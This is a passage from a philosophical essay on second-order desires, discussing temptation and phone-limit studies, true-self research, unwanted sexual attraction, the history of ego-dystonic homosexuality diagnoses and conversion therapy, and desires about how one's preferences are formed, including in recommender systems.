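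This adds a distinction that Frankfurt's vocabulary leaves out, between wanting a desire you can already describe well and wanting one you can't. The physician can describe the craving he wants because he has spent years listening to patients who have it. Ruth can't yet do the same for the love of music. Her second-order desire helps to produce that love, which then corrects her idea of what she wanted to want as she learns to hear more. She might have hoped for something soothing and find, a year later, that she wants a quartet to be more like an argument.

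Callard holds that an aspirant's efforts should be judged by the values of the person she is trying to become, rather than by those she starts with. But people can aspire to the wrong thing. A sect recruit may also feel that he doesn't yet grasp the sect's worth, and may later be glad that he persisted. Callard regards aspiration as a kind of learning, so she can say that the recruit has nothing of value to learn. That may be true, but neither he nor Ruth can check it in advance.

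### What people do about temptation

In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues studied how people manage their desires in daily life. They gave 205 adults, mostly students, in and around Würzburg, Germany, a handheld device that signalled seven times a day for a week. At each signal, participants reported any desire from the past half hour. They rated its strength from 0 to 7 and its conflict with their other goals from 0 to 4, and said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

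The participants reported 7,827 desires. About 47 per cent conflicted at least mildly with another goal, and participants tried to resist 42 per cent. They acted on 70 per cent of the desires they didn't resist and on 17 per cent of those they did. Resistance may not explain the whole gap, because participants chose which desires to resist.

Hofmann and colleagues found essentially no relation between the strength of a desire and how much it conflicted with the person's goals (the correlation was 0.0003), and people resisted strong desires about as often as weak ones. They note that this doesn't support the idea that resisting a desire weakens it, but that testing this properly would require tracking desires over time. A week of single ratings would hardly show a craving fading over six months.

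The same study offers some support for avoiding temptation instead of fighting it. People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported weaker desires and less conflict, and they resisted less often. Their desires also tended to be of kinds that independent raters judged somewhat less problematic for an average person. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that such people arrange their lives so that temptations seldom arise. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, 2026) also links self-control with shaping situations in advance. But a questionnaire can't show that these people's choices weakened their desires, since some of them may have had milder desires all along.

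When someone nearby was already doing what participants wanted to do, they resisted the desire 28 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent otherwise, and were more likely to give in. But they didn't report stronger desires. If the desire to listen to music works like desires for cake and cigarettes, being among music lovers may keep Ruth at a concert without making her want to be there.

None of these questions asked people whether they wanted to have their desires. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, sorted the 7,573 goals that the same participants named as conflicting with a desire. Academic success and using time efficiently came up most often. A clash between wanting a nap and wanting to pass an exam is a conflict between first-order desires. The goal closest to a second-order desire was ending a dependence, named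 155 times, or about 2 per cent of the total. Resisting a desire is closer to having a second-order desire, because someone who resists usually wants the desire not to move him to act, which is a second-order volition. But he may also turn down cake because he wants to lose weight, with no view about his desire for it.

Temptation may be a poor model for Ruth's problem. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* draws on 41,461 reports from daily life, about a third of which included a self-control conflict. People had trouble starting an activity in 17.6 per cent of all reports and trouble continuing in 9.2 per cent, but faced temptation in only 7.1 per cent. Studying was the activity they most often had trouble starting. The reports record conflicts between a goal and what someone feels like doing, so they aren't a measure of second-order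 desires either. Still, a student who can't make himself open a book may well be missing a desire he would like to have, whereas philosophers writing about addiction have concentrated on desires that people would like to lose.

### Limits people set on their phones

In the Würzburg data, participants failed most often at resisting media use, giving in to 42 per cent of the media desires they tried to resist. More recent field experiments have tested whether people resist better when they can restrict their own options in advance.

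*Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The economists gave some participants, chosen at random, a tool for setting daily time limits on their own phone apps, and did not pay them to use it. Over twelve weeks, these participants spent about 22 minutes a day less on social media, web browsing and video than people without the tool, a reduction of roughly 16 per cent. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between resisted and unresisted desires.

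Setting a limit at noon for the evening looks very much like a second-order volition, since the person expects to want her phone later and wants that desire not to move her. The economists instead describe it as a disagreement between what someone prefers now and what she will prefer later, where both preferences are about using the phone and neither is about a desire. The experiment doesn't show which description is right. The 22 minutes also don't show that anyone wanted the phone less, because a person can obey a limit while longing to break it.

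Another part of the experiment reveals more about the desire itself. The economists paid a separate group to cut down for three weeks. This group used their phones about 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, and about 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the three weeks after. Since the payments had ended by then, something about the participants must have changed, and the economists take it to be habit. But the money had supplied the motive, so a second-order desire didn't necessarily start the change.

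In *Directing Smartphone Use through the Self-Nudge App One Sec* (2023), Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen followed 280 people who used a program that makes them wait briefly before a chosen app opens and then lets them cancel. People cancelled about 36 per cent of the time, and by the sixth week they tried to open the chosen apps 37 per cent less often than in the first. An attempt comes before the delay, so the fall in attempts suggests that the urge itself had weakened. However, the comparison was with the same people's first week, and some may have grown tired of the delay or used a laptop instead.

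A direct test would be to ask people at each signal whether they wished they didn't have the desire, and then track its strength for several months. Without such data, the experiments support only the claim that people who object to how they behave can change their behaviour by arranging things in advance, and that the underlying urge may sometimes weaken afterwards.

### Wanting what looks good

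Ruth may be less sincere than she thinks, because classical music has prestige. The economist Robin Hanson thinks considerations like prestige explain most conflicts between what people want and what they want to want. In his blog post *Wanting To Want*, he gives the example of attraction, where people care a great deal about looks and are disturbed to find that they care less about intelligence than they would like.

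Hanson compares choosing a partner to choosing fruit. Someone who sees colours poorly and has to grab fruit from a pile in a hurry will pay little attention to colour, because he can't judge it well. Similarly, people who are good at recognising intelligence will tend to give it more weight when they choose a partner. Since it usually takes intelligence to recognise it, caring about intelligence makes a person look intelligent. Evolution may therefore have shaped people to believe, and to convince others, that they care about it more than they do. Hanson concludes that, in general, "we want to want what makes us look good to others". He adds that what people want to want isn't obviously morally better than what they actually want.

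Pizarro and colleagues' experiments fit Hanson's view quite well. Their students gave less credit for a kind act when the person rejected the impulse behind it, so people can gain by seeming to have the right second-order desires. But the view explains some cases much better than others. A smoker who wants to lose his craving because cigarettes are expensive isn't showing off, and neither is a lawyer who wishes she cared less about work even though her firm admires long hours. The phone limits are also hard for it to explain, because people set them on their own devices, where hardly anyone else would notice.

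A defender of Hanson could say that people deceive others best when they have first deceived themselves, and so will sometimes make efforts in private. This makes the view harder to test. It would be more useful to ask what someone does when appearing to have the desire and acting on it require different things. If Ruth only wanted to look cultivated, she would go to the concerts but not spend Tuesday evenings listening to Brahms alone.

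Failure doesn't prove insincerity either. A participant in the forum thread on the brain's reward system imagines two brothers who are addicted to cigarettes and want to quit. One succeeds, and the other keeps trying but smokes for the rest of his life. It would be odd to conclude that they had opposite values about smoking.

Even where Hanson is right, he explains where a second-order desire comes from, and a desire that began in vanity can still change what a person wants. Ruth might start going to concerts to impress her husband's friends and end up loving the music.

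### Two ordinary desires in conflict

A commenter on *Wanting To Want* proposed dropping talk of levels of desire and thinking of the mind as a set of programs, each with a simple directive, that interfere with one another. On this view, a smoker who says he wants not to want cigarettes is reporting two first-order desires, one for cigarettes and one for, say, healthy lungs.

This is probably right about many people. One could test whether it is right about a particular smoker by offering him a choice between a pill that removes the craving and a pill that makes smoking harmless and free. If he would be equally happy with either, he objects to the damage and the expense, but if he would take the first pill because he dislikes being someone who thinks about cigarettes all day, he objects to the craving.

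But the proposal doesn't work for people who have no conflict to report, such as Frankfurt's physician, who isn't torn about taking the drug. Ruth's conflict on Tuesdays between the quartet and the crime series exists only because she wants to acquire a taste. Even a smoker who cares only about his lungs can form two different plans. He can hide the cigarettes, which leaves his craving as it was, or use nicotine patches to reduce it. Any explanation of why he bought the patches has to mention that he wanted to change the craving. The commenter's description also includes higher-level software meant to mediate among the other programs, which reintroduces something like a level.

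### One learning system

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, denies that the levels correspond to separate parts of a person. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (revised in 2026), he describes each thought as having a valence, meaning that it is motivating or off-putting. Motivating thoughts stay in mind and lead to planning, while off-putting ones drop out. These valences all come from the same combination of learning from experience and innate drives, such as hunger and the desire for other people's admiration. Byrnes thinks the neurons behind someone's desire for justice are probably only a centimetre or two from those that respond to an empty stomach, and that they affect motivation in much the same way.

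Byrnes's main example is a man lying in bed with a train to catch. The thought of the soft pillow motivates him, and so does the thought of himself getting up, but only the second is about himself. Byrnes argues here and in an earlier essay, *The Active Self*, that people experience self-reflective motivations like this as their own desires. When a motivating thought becomes off-putting as soon as the person pictures himself acting on it, he experiences it as an urge from outside.

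This may explain why planning seems to help second-order desires more than the desires they oppose. The man can promise himself a mocha at the station if he gets there early. To make such a plan, he has to think about how he will react, and so about himself. A smoker who has resolved to quit will find it harder to plan a way to break his resolution. He might think of driving to a friend's house, where the smell of smoke would overcome his commitment. But to make that plan he has to picture himself smoking, which puts him off. He is more likely to get a cigarette through a quick plan that he carries out before he thinks about himself.

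Byrnes describes willpower as keeping one's attention on the thought of getting up instead of letting it shift to the pillow. Since this often fails, he suggests that effortful attention is innately unpleasant. He knows of no experiment that has looked for the brain signal this would require. His account as a whole is a framework for interpreting everyday experience, not an experimental result.

If Byrnes is right, most of the layered account of desire still holds. Frankfurt defined the levels by what a desire is about, and one learning system can produce both a desire for tobacco and a desire about that desire, much as one language can contain sentences about the weather and sentences about sentences. Byrnes's self-reflective thoughts aren't quite second-order desires, because a man can be drawn to the picture of himself on the train without having any attitude to his desire to stay in bed.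 Byrnes's view more seriously challenges the idea that the unwilling addict's craving is an outside force, since it implies that the craving only seems foreign because of how the addict pictures himself.

Quintin Pope, another contributor to the 2022 thread, emphasises competition within the brain. The brain gradually prunes circuits it doesn't use, so a circuit lasts longer if it leads the person into situations that use it. Pope infers that established values influence which new ones take hold. In his example, someone who has long valued not stealing encounters utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall. That view might permit robbing a bank. He can reject it, apply it only to questions such as where to donate, or adopt a version with a rule against theft. Ruth's wish to love quartets would likewise have to compete with the tastes she already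 spends her evenings on. Another participant thought the claim about self-preserving circuits was too strong, and Pope warned that treating circuits as distinct parties is a simplification.

### Values with many parts

It is also hard to say exactly what a person wants when she wants to value something. The essay *Ah Motiva 2* argues that a single human value is made up of many elements in the mind that also serve other purposes, rather than being one item such as a concept or a plan. In a friendship, for example, a person notices his friend across the street sooner than he would notice an acquaintance, and this can revive the friendship if it has been fading. Some of his skills and pastimes also go better with the friend there, so practicing them reminds him of her. If he kept only a rush of warmth on seeing her, the warmth might soon fade, because nothing would draw him back into their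 old ways of being together.

The essay has a consequence for second-order desires, although it doesn't discuss whether people can approve of their values. If loving classical music is like friendship, Ruth can't acquire that love just by adding one desire. She needs to recognise a theme when it returns, remember how another quartet played the same passage, and notice a concert poster she would once have walked past. That would help explain why wanting to love the music doesn't directly produce the love, and why a person may need to use several methods for months.

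It also makes approval less precise. Ruth may approve of loving music but find that her love of it comes with impatience towards people who talk during the slow movement. She could wish to keep the love and lose the impatience, but the same trained attention may cause both. Cravings are probably easier to single out, since a smoker can often say exactly which urge he wants to lose and when it comes.

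Approval is still possible, since people approve of marriages and cities without being able to list everything in them. The essay also allows that someone can write down that so-and-so is a good friend, and that the note can partly stand in for the scattered habits if he trusts it later. But the note records what he cared about when he wrote it, and his habits may have changed since.

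## Unwanted sexual attraction

A sexual attraction is often as easy to identify as a craving but much harder to change, and many people have attractions they wish they didn't. Sexual attraction is therefore a good test of the idea that a person's second-order desires show where she stands.

### Three people who want to lose a desire

Claire is married and has become strongly attracted to a colleague. Daniel belongs to a conservative church and is attracted to men. Martin is sexually attracted to children and has never acted on it. Each wants to lose the attraction and wants some other desire to govern what they do in the meantime.

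In Frankfurt's terms, each of these people has a first-order desire, a second-order desire to be rid of it, and a second-order volition that it not move them to act. Claire's case fits only if we assume she wants to lose her attraction to her colleague. Many married people enjoy such an attraction and only want not to act on it, so they have the volition without the desire to be rid of the attraction.

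Their reasons are quite different. Claire's is a promise she made to her husband. She sees nothing wrong with the attraction itself, and would have welcomed it before she married. If her husband released her from the promise, or the marriage ended, most of her objection would disappear.

Daniel's objection depends on a teaching that sex between men is sinful. He learned it as a boy, along with his neighbours' contempt for gay men. If the teaching is false, he would wrong nobody by dating a man who wants to date him.

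Martin objects to his attraction because children can't consent and acting on it would seriously harm a child. Nobody could release him from this reason, and a man who was content with the same attraction would have just as strong a reason never to act on it. Martin's second-order desire to be rid of the attraction may help him restrain himself, but restraint would be right even without that desire.

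### If the same level always won

The view that a second-order desire always reflects what a person really wants sounds right for Claire and Martin, but it also implies that Daniel's attraction is foreign to him, however he came to reject it. A community could then determine who its gay members really are by shaming them thoroughly enough as children. If the shaming left a man with divided feelings about his attraction, there would still be some reason to count the attraction as his, but there would be none if the shaming worked completely. Friedman's point that a person's highest principles may themselves be products of her upbringing is especially relevant here.

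Many people would like to tell Daniel that his attraction shows what he really wants. But if attraction always shows this, then Claire really wants an affair and her fidelity is a pretence, though she has cared about her marriage for years and has known her colleague for six weeks. Martin's restraint would be a pretence too. None of them chose the attraction or can switch it off, but that is also true of a phobia, and people don't usually think that someone's fear of lifts shows what he values.

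One could also decline to identify the true self with either side of the conflict. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) discusses Mark Pierpont, a follower of the ex-gay movement, whose members try to leave same-sex attraction behind. The philosopher Joshua Knobe had used Pierpont's case to ask which side people count as the true self. The writer Noah Millman replied that, from Pierpont's own perspective, the real him is probably the one in conflict. On Millman's view, the desires and the repression both come from Pierpont, rather than from the devil or society.

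Millman's description seems accurate, and it fits Scanlon's view that people's spontaneous reactions and their reflective judgements both belong to them. But it doesn't help a man in Pierpont's position decide whether to look for a boyfriend, marry a woman or live alone. To decide that, he needs to know whether his reasons for rejecting the attraction are good.

### Where the rejection came from

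Claire can say when she made her promise and why it matters to her, and anyone can check Martin's reason. Daniel is in a weaker position. His attraction has no victim, so the case against it rests entirely on his conviction that it is wrong, which he acquired from people who would have punished him for disagreeing. Under such pressure, a boy may begin by pretending to be repelled by the idea of sex with men and end up sincerely repelled by it. His sincerity as an adult would then be poor evidence that the rejection is his own. People disagree about what counts as a fair test of how a desire was formed, but Daniel's case shows why one might want such a test.

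Daniel can reasonably reply that his faith is not a layer of fear on top of his sexuality. He has prayed every day for twenty years, and he has read the arguments against his church's position and found them unconvincing. He didn't choose his attraction either, so its origins don't make it any more his own. Someone raised by liberal parents learned to approve of same-sex relationships, and nobody asks her to trace that approval to its source before it counts as hers. Monks and nuns give up marriage for their faith, and most people accept that they are sincere. If Daniel has built his life around his faith, it may be his deeper commitment, even though the attraction is sometimes stronger.

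This reply defeats the quick argument that Daniel's rejection isn't his because somebody taught it to him. But while his faith can give him a reason to be celibate, it doesn't so easily give him a reason to be disgusted with himself for having the attraction, and he could lose that disgust without giving up his faith. Catholic teaching, for instance, treats same-sex acts as sinful but not the inclination towards them. If Daniel's church also condemns greed, and he feels no comparable disgust when he is greedy, then his neighbours' contempt probably explains part of his reaction.

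He might also keep his faith but come to think, as many believers have, that his church has misread its scriptures. Or he might examine all of this and still reject the attraction. In that case, an outsider who insists that the real Daniel is the gay one needs a better argument than the claim that Daniel's religion is mistaken.

### Whom observers call the real person

Outsiders do seem to use their own moral views to make this judgement. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran three studies of how people identify another person's "true self". In the first, participants read about someone very unlike themselves whose behaviour had changed. Some changes were for the better, such as a deadbeat father reforming, some were for the worse, and some were neutral, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, their surface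 self, or neither. They were more likely to attribute a change to the true self when it was for the better.

The second study used changes on which liberals and conservatives disagree. In one item, quoted in WORLD's *The real me*, a man called Jim used to be homosexual, but is now married to a woman and no longer has sex with men. Participants rated how far they agreed that something deep within Jim had always been calling him to stop, and that "then this true self emerged". Conservatives tended to agree and liberals didn't. The pattern reversed for changes in a liberal direction.

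These studies were small, with 130 and 201 participants, and the political effect was weak. It accounted for about 4 per cent of the relevant variation in ratings, with a margin of error that extended to zero. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, therefore repeated both studies with 803 Americans and slightly adapted stories. Each participant read about four changes for the better and four for the worse. On average, participants attributed 2.7 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.1 of the four bad ones. On a nine-point scale of how true the changed person was being to himself, good changes averaged 6.8 and bad ones 5.2.

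The political effect was much larger than in the original, at about 35 per cent of the relevant variation. Lee and Feldman used four changes in a conservative direction: from gay to straight, unpatriotic to patriotic, atheist to religious, and promiscuous to monogamous. The liberal ones included a sexist who came to believe in equality and a greedy person who became generous. These are the average ratings, where a higher number means that participants saw more of the true self in the change:

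| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The averages combine four items on each side, so they don't show how large the difference was for sexual orientation alone. The liberal changes were also less divisive, since few conservatives object to generosity. From the most liberal participants to the most conservative, ratings of the conservative changes rose from 4.3 to 7.0, while ratings of the liberal changes fell only from 6.2 to 5.5.

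In the first study, the psychologists described the surface self to participants as the things a person learned from society or others. Participants who chose between the two answers therefore had to treat what a person has learned as superficial, but Daniel denies that this is true of his faith.

The first two studies describe people who have already changed, whereas Daniel is still in conflict. In their third study, Newman and colleagues described a man whose attraction to other men conflicted with his belief that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more likely to assign the attraction to his true self, and conservatives the belief. People tended to assign whichever side they considered good to the true self, regardless of whether a belief or a feeling lay behind the behaviour, which counts against the explanation that liberals simply trust feelings more than beliefs.

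Results like these also weaken Frankfurt's use of the unwilling addict. Readers who agree that the craving isn't really the addict's own may be responding to his rejection of it or to their own view that drug addiction is bad. According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, researchers can separate these explanations by also asking about someone who rejects a desire to do something good. People tend to say that this desire belongs to her true self, although they say that a rejected desire to do something bad lies outside it. If rejection alone mattered, they would have placed both desires outside the true self.

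This also bears on the experiments by Pizarro and colleagues, in which students excused impulsive bad acts but gave full credit for impulsive good ones. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2015) reports five experiments suggesting that belief in a good true self affects whether people think someone deserves praise or blame, and what they think he values. The students may have assumed that the man who gave away his coat was good deep down, and inferred from this that he wanted to feel sympathy.

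Liberals may still be right about Daniel. If same-sex relationships are good, he has a strong reason to stop rejecting his attraction. But that is a moral argument, and calling the attraction "the real Daniel" makes a moral judgment look like a discovery about him.

Daniel's own sense of who he is may be no more independent. In Lee and Feldman's study, people rated their own true self at 83 out of 100 for moral goodness and the average person's at 72. If Daniel thinks of himself the same way, believing that his attraction is sinful will make it feel foreign to him. He can't then treat that feeling as further evidence that he ought to reject the attraction.

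### A diagnosis based on wanting to change

Psychiatrists once had a diagnosis for people like Daniel. The 1952 and 1968 editions of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) classed homosexuality itself as a disorder. In December 1973 the association's trustees voted to replace that diagnosis with "sexual orientation disturbance", which covered only gay people who were troubled by their orientation or wanted to change it.

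The third edition, in 1980, renamed this diagnosis "ego-dystonic homosexuality", meaning homosexuality at odds with how a person wants to be. To receive the diagnosis, a person had to say that his homosexual arousal was unwanted and a persistent source of distress. He also had to want heterosexual relationships that his lack of heterosexual arousal made difficult. In effect, the diagnosis required a second-order desire, so a man who had the same attractions but didn't want to lose them would not have a disorder.

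Critics pointed out that the manual had no matching diagnosis for a straight person who wished to be gay. They also thought it perverse to raise a child to be ashamed of his attractions and then treat the resulting distress as a symptom of those attractions. The association removed the diagnosis in 1987, but a catch-all category mentioned marked distress about one's sexual orientation until the fifth edition in 2013.

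The World Health Organization moved more slowly. The tenth edition of its *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-10), endorsed in 1990, stated that sexual orientation is not in itself a disorder. But it included "egodystonic sexual orientation" for people who wished theirs were different and might seek treatment to change it. A working group that reviewed the category found no good clinical use for it, since doctors could already diagnose and treat depression or anxiety in gay patients as they would in anyone else. The World Health Assembly adopted the next edition, ICD-11, without the category in 2019, and it took effect in 2022.

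The old diagnosis recognized a conflict between two desires but treated the attraction as the disorder. The conflict itself didn't require this, since a therapist could equally have concluded that the patient's shame needed treatment.

Martin, by contrast, could still receive a diagnosis under ICD-11, which includes one for a sustained attraction to children if the person has acted on it or is markedly distressed by it. His own rejection of his attraction can therefore help to qualify him. For unusual sexual interests that involve only consenting adults, ICD-11 excludes distress that results simply from other people's rejection or the fear of it. A doctor who applies this rule has to ask where the patient's objection came from, much as one might ask Daniel.

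### Trying to change orientation

Daniel is unlikely to satisfy his second-order desire. People have tried to change sexual orientation with talking therapy, prayer, hormones and electric shocks. A task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed 83 studies and reported in 2009 that few were rigorous and that lasting change was uncommon. In some early experiments with unpleasant stimuli, men became less aroused by other men but no more aroused by women. Participants in various studies reported depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts.

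The best-known evidence that therapy or religious ministry could change sexual orientation came from the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who had helped to remove homosexuality from the DSM. In 2003 he reported interviews with 200 people who said they had changed in this way, many of them substantially. But he had chosen people because they claimed success, and he could not check what they told him. In 2012 he withdrew his conclusion and apologised to gay people who had wasted time on such therapy.

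Attractions sometimes shift without anyone trying to change them. The psychologist Lisa Diamond followed a group of women for ten years and found that many changed how they described their sexuality, some more than once. This doesn't show that people can change their attractions on purpose.

More recent research has focused on harm. Using a survey of 1,518 American adults who were lesbian, gay, bisexual or of another sexual minority, Blosnich and colleagues (2020) found that the 7 per cent who had been through efforts to change their orientation had nearly twice the odds of ever having considered suicide as those who had not. A 2024 study in *The Lancet Psychiatry* of more than 4,400 American sexual and gender minority adults also found more depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidality among those who recalled conversion practices.

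These surveys can't fully separate cause and effect, because people who are already in despair about their orientation may be more likely to seek change. The sociologist Paul Sullins (2022) argued that many people in the earlier survey had been suicidal before the therapy rather than after it, and that the link disappeared once he took this into account. Blosnich and colleagues rejected his analysis. The evidence that these efforts fail is therefore firmer than any estimate of how much harm they cause. But if a treatment doesn't work, even a modest risk of harm makes it not worth trying. Patients may also blame themselves for not having wanted to change enough.

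### A pill that worked

Failure and harm would be enough to settle the practical question today, but philosophers have also asked what would follow if somebody invented a safe and effective drug that changed attraction. Few people would want to keep it from Martin. Claire might reasonably use it too, though she might first ask whether she could learn something about her marriage from the attraction. Most of the dispute is about Daniel's case.

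The argument for letting him have the drug is that he is an adult who has thought for years about what he wants. Someone who refuses him has to say that his faith isn't a good enough reason, which doctors don't usually decide. He also has to live with the refusal, in loneliness or in a conflict he expects to last the rest of his life.

Candice Delmas and Sean Aas argued in 2018 that, in an ideally just society, the ability to widen, narrow or experiment with one's basic sexual preferences would give everyone more freedom. But they think nobody should develop technology for this in societies as hostile to gay people as present ones. Parents could press it on their children, and governments could press it on everyone. Even without force, each gay person who used it to become straight would leave fewer openly gay people, and those who remained might face more pressure to do the same, which could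 leave them less free.

It seems harsh to make Daniel suffer for other people's progress. Most people don't think a gay man in a violently hostile town has a duty to come out, however much it might help his neighbours. But Delmas and Aas's argument is about developing the drug, and one can consistently hold that researchers shouldn't create it even though Daniel would do nothing wrong by taking it.

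Another common worry is that the drug would undermine the case for gay equality, since people could no longer say that being gay isn't a choice. This worry is less serious than it looks, because discriminating against people for their religion is wrong even though they can change it.

The layered picture on its own favours giving Daniel the pill, because the pill would satisfy his second-order desire. But a second pill that removed his conviction that same-sex relationships are wrong would end his conflict equally well. He would probably be appalled by the offer, because he would see it as an attack on his faith. A gay man at peace with his sexuality would be just as appalled by the first pill. So Daniel wants the conflict to end, but he also cares whether he loses the attraction or the conviction. Asking him afterwards whether he was glad wouldn't help anyone judge between the pills, since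 either would probably leave him content.

### Wanting to be attracted to more people

Some people want to gain attractions rather than lose them. A man might notice that he has only ever been attracted to thin white women and wish he weren't so limited. He resembles Ruth, who wants to acquire a love of string quartets, except that his reason may have more to do with justice than with what he is missing.

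In *Sexual Desire and Structural Injustice*, O'Shea argues that patterns of sexual desire can be unjust. Figures from dating sites suggest that in some places people routinely pass over black women and Asian men. This can deprive them of intimacy, long-term relationships, self-respect and the financial advantages of a shared household. Asian men are stereotyped as passive, while men are expected to be confident and active, so women are less likely to desire them. These men have little power to change the stereotype or the expectation. O'Shea calls this kind of injustice "orectic", meaning that it arises from the distribution or character of people's desires. He also insists that nobody has a duty to desire anyone or a right to be desired.

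Asking people to try to change their attractions only makes sense if they have some control over them, and O'Shea draws on philosophers who think people have some indirect control. Megan Mitchell and Mark Wells point out that a person can't decide to like mushrooms but may come to like them by eating them, and that socialising with a wider range of people might similarly lead to new attractions. Ann Cahill compares desire to laughter. People can't help laughing at a joke, but they can gradually develop a less racist sense of humour. Neither comparison shows how large a change is possible, and becoming attracted to women at all may be a much larger change than coming to find more women attractive.

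The critic Andrea Long Chu thinks that nothing good comes of making desire conform to political principle, and that people who judge desires by their politics will soon prescribe some and forbid others. Her warning has some force because a church has already done this to Daniel. Someone who objects to what the church did should be able to explain why it is all right for progressive friends to make a man feel guilty about whom he is attracted to.

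The best explanation is that the reasons are different. A racial aversion can contribute to other people's disadvantages, while Daniel's attraction harms nobody. The methods can also differ, since a man can widen his circle of friends without being ashamed of the attractions he already has. But if his friends rely on shame, Chu's objection applies to them too.

Such an effort could also be unpleasant for the person it is directed at. Few people would be flattered to learn that a lover had trained himself, out of a sense of fairness, to overcome his indifference to them. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan makes this point bluntly, though she still thinks politics affects who is desired. People usually want a partner to desire them as individuals, and a lover who is thinking about justice may not desire them in that way.

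A drug might avoid some of this awkwardness. In Ted Chiang's story *Liking What You See*, a device stops people from perceiving differences in physical beauty, but not from feeling attraction. Its users could choose partners for their kindness or humor, and people with unfashionable faces would have a better chance of being chosen. Such a device seems safer than the pill Daniel wants because it would add attractions without removing any. But if it also made gay users attracted to the other sex, families could press them to settle for a straight marriage, so Delmas and Aas's worry would still apply, in a milder form.

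O'Shea thinks that people share a responsibility to change the social conditions that shape desire, and he puts less weight on individuals training their own desires. For example, if more films cast Asian men as romantic leads, some viewers might grow up finding a wider range of men attractive without trying to.

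## Desires about how one's desires are formed

Lena minded how she had come to want to run, but not the desire itself. Process desires like hers are common. Most people expect marriage and parenthood to change what they care about and don't mind this, but they would hate for brainwashing to cause the same changes.

### Four people and their desires

Ines took piano lessons because she hoped to come to love playing, and she did. George gives a tenth of his salary to charity and is glad that he cares about people he used to ignore. He has just learned that the change began when a colleague secretly drugged his coffee, and he is furious about it. Victor takes steroid tablets for a lung disease, although his doctor warned him that they might make him crave food. He now lies awake wanting toast and wishes he didn't, but he would take the tablets again. Paula craves a drug that somebody slipped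 into her drink, and she objects to both the craving and how she got it.

| | Accepts how the desire arose | Rejects how the desire arose |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts having the desire | Ines: a love of the piano, from lessons she chose | George: generosity, from a secret drug |
| Rejects having the desire | Victor: a craving for food, a known side effect of a medicine he chose | Paula: a craving, from a spiked drink |

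George and Victor show that process desires are distinct from desires about content. If they were the same, a person would always accept both a desire and how it arose, or reject both.

George may care only about the content of his desires, and object to secret drugs because they might give him desires he wouldn't want. Someone who can drug his coffee could next make him gullible or cruel. But suppose the drug can produce only generosity and the colleague used up the only dose. Some people in George's place would stop minding, while others would still mind that nobody had asked them, and their objection isn't a means to having better desires. Even the people who stop minding had a process desire before, though an instrumental one, because they were against secret drugs in general, including drugs that would produce desires they had never thought about.

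A record of George's preferences would leave all this out. His preferences before and after the drug might be exactly those of a man who became generous after working in a refugee camp. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) is a paper on designing AI systems and institutions around what people value. It argues more generally that models that describe people only by their preferences tend to treat every change of preference as equally valid, because they leave out the details that would justify some changes and not others.

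### Where a change leads and how it happens

People also have wishes about changes to their desires that haven't happened yet. These wishes can concern the direction of a change (which desire the person would gain or lose) or the means that bring it about.

A woman who wants to like fish more may just have an ordinary desire for fish that conflicts with her desire for chips. But suppose she wants her tastes to follow whatever good nutritional research finds, without knowing whether it will favour fish or lentils. Her wish can't just be a desire for fish that is losing to a desire for chips, because it is about how her tastes are formed and doesn't favour any particular food. Similarly, a student may go to university hoping that good arguments will change her politics, without knowing which views they will lead her to.

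People can also care about both which desires they have and how they come to have them. A smoker may want to lose his craving but not want his doctor to frighten him out of it with a faked X-ray. Even if George had spent years wishing he were more generous, he could still object to the drug that made him so.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish meta-preferences, which are about what one's preferences are or will be, from preference-change preferences, which are about how those preferences form. They hold that a change can give someone the preferences she wants and still be objectionable because of how it happened.

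The distinction matters for recommender systems, the programs that choose which songs or videos to offer people. These programs often change people's tastes while learning them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) points out that people bring about some of these changes themselves and want them, whether or not the program contributed. A woman who wants to like jazz, for example, may let a music app lead her to it. Ashton and Franklin conclude that any solution to manipulation has to take into account what users want to want. George's case suggests that this isn't enough, because the designers of a program to give him generous impulses would also need to know which ways of making him generous he would accept.

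If the person concerned answers both questions, the answers reproduce the table. But Franklin and colleagues also suggest which process desires people have good reason to hold. In their view, people should favour methods that aren't manipulative and that serve their interests and goals. They take their definition of manipulation from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who counts influence as manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. George's colleague could claim to have served George's interests, and even his goals, so only the condition about manipulation clearly counts against him.

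Victor's craving raises a question about that ban. The steroids increased his appetite without engaging his capacity for choice, and the drug didn't engage George's either. But Victor had chosen to take the steroids. Reflective choice apparently has to be involved at some point in forming a desire, though not at every step.

### Whether the person would have resisted

People rarely watch their desires forming, so a test of the process has to cover cases in which nobody was paying attention. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, proposed one. He wanted to know when a person is autonomous relative to a desire, meaning that the desire is her own in the way that self-government requires. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which come to this:

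1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Minimal rationality requires only that a person's beliefs don't contradict one another in obvious ways and that, if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, she also prefers tea to cocoa.

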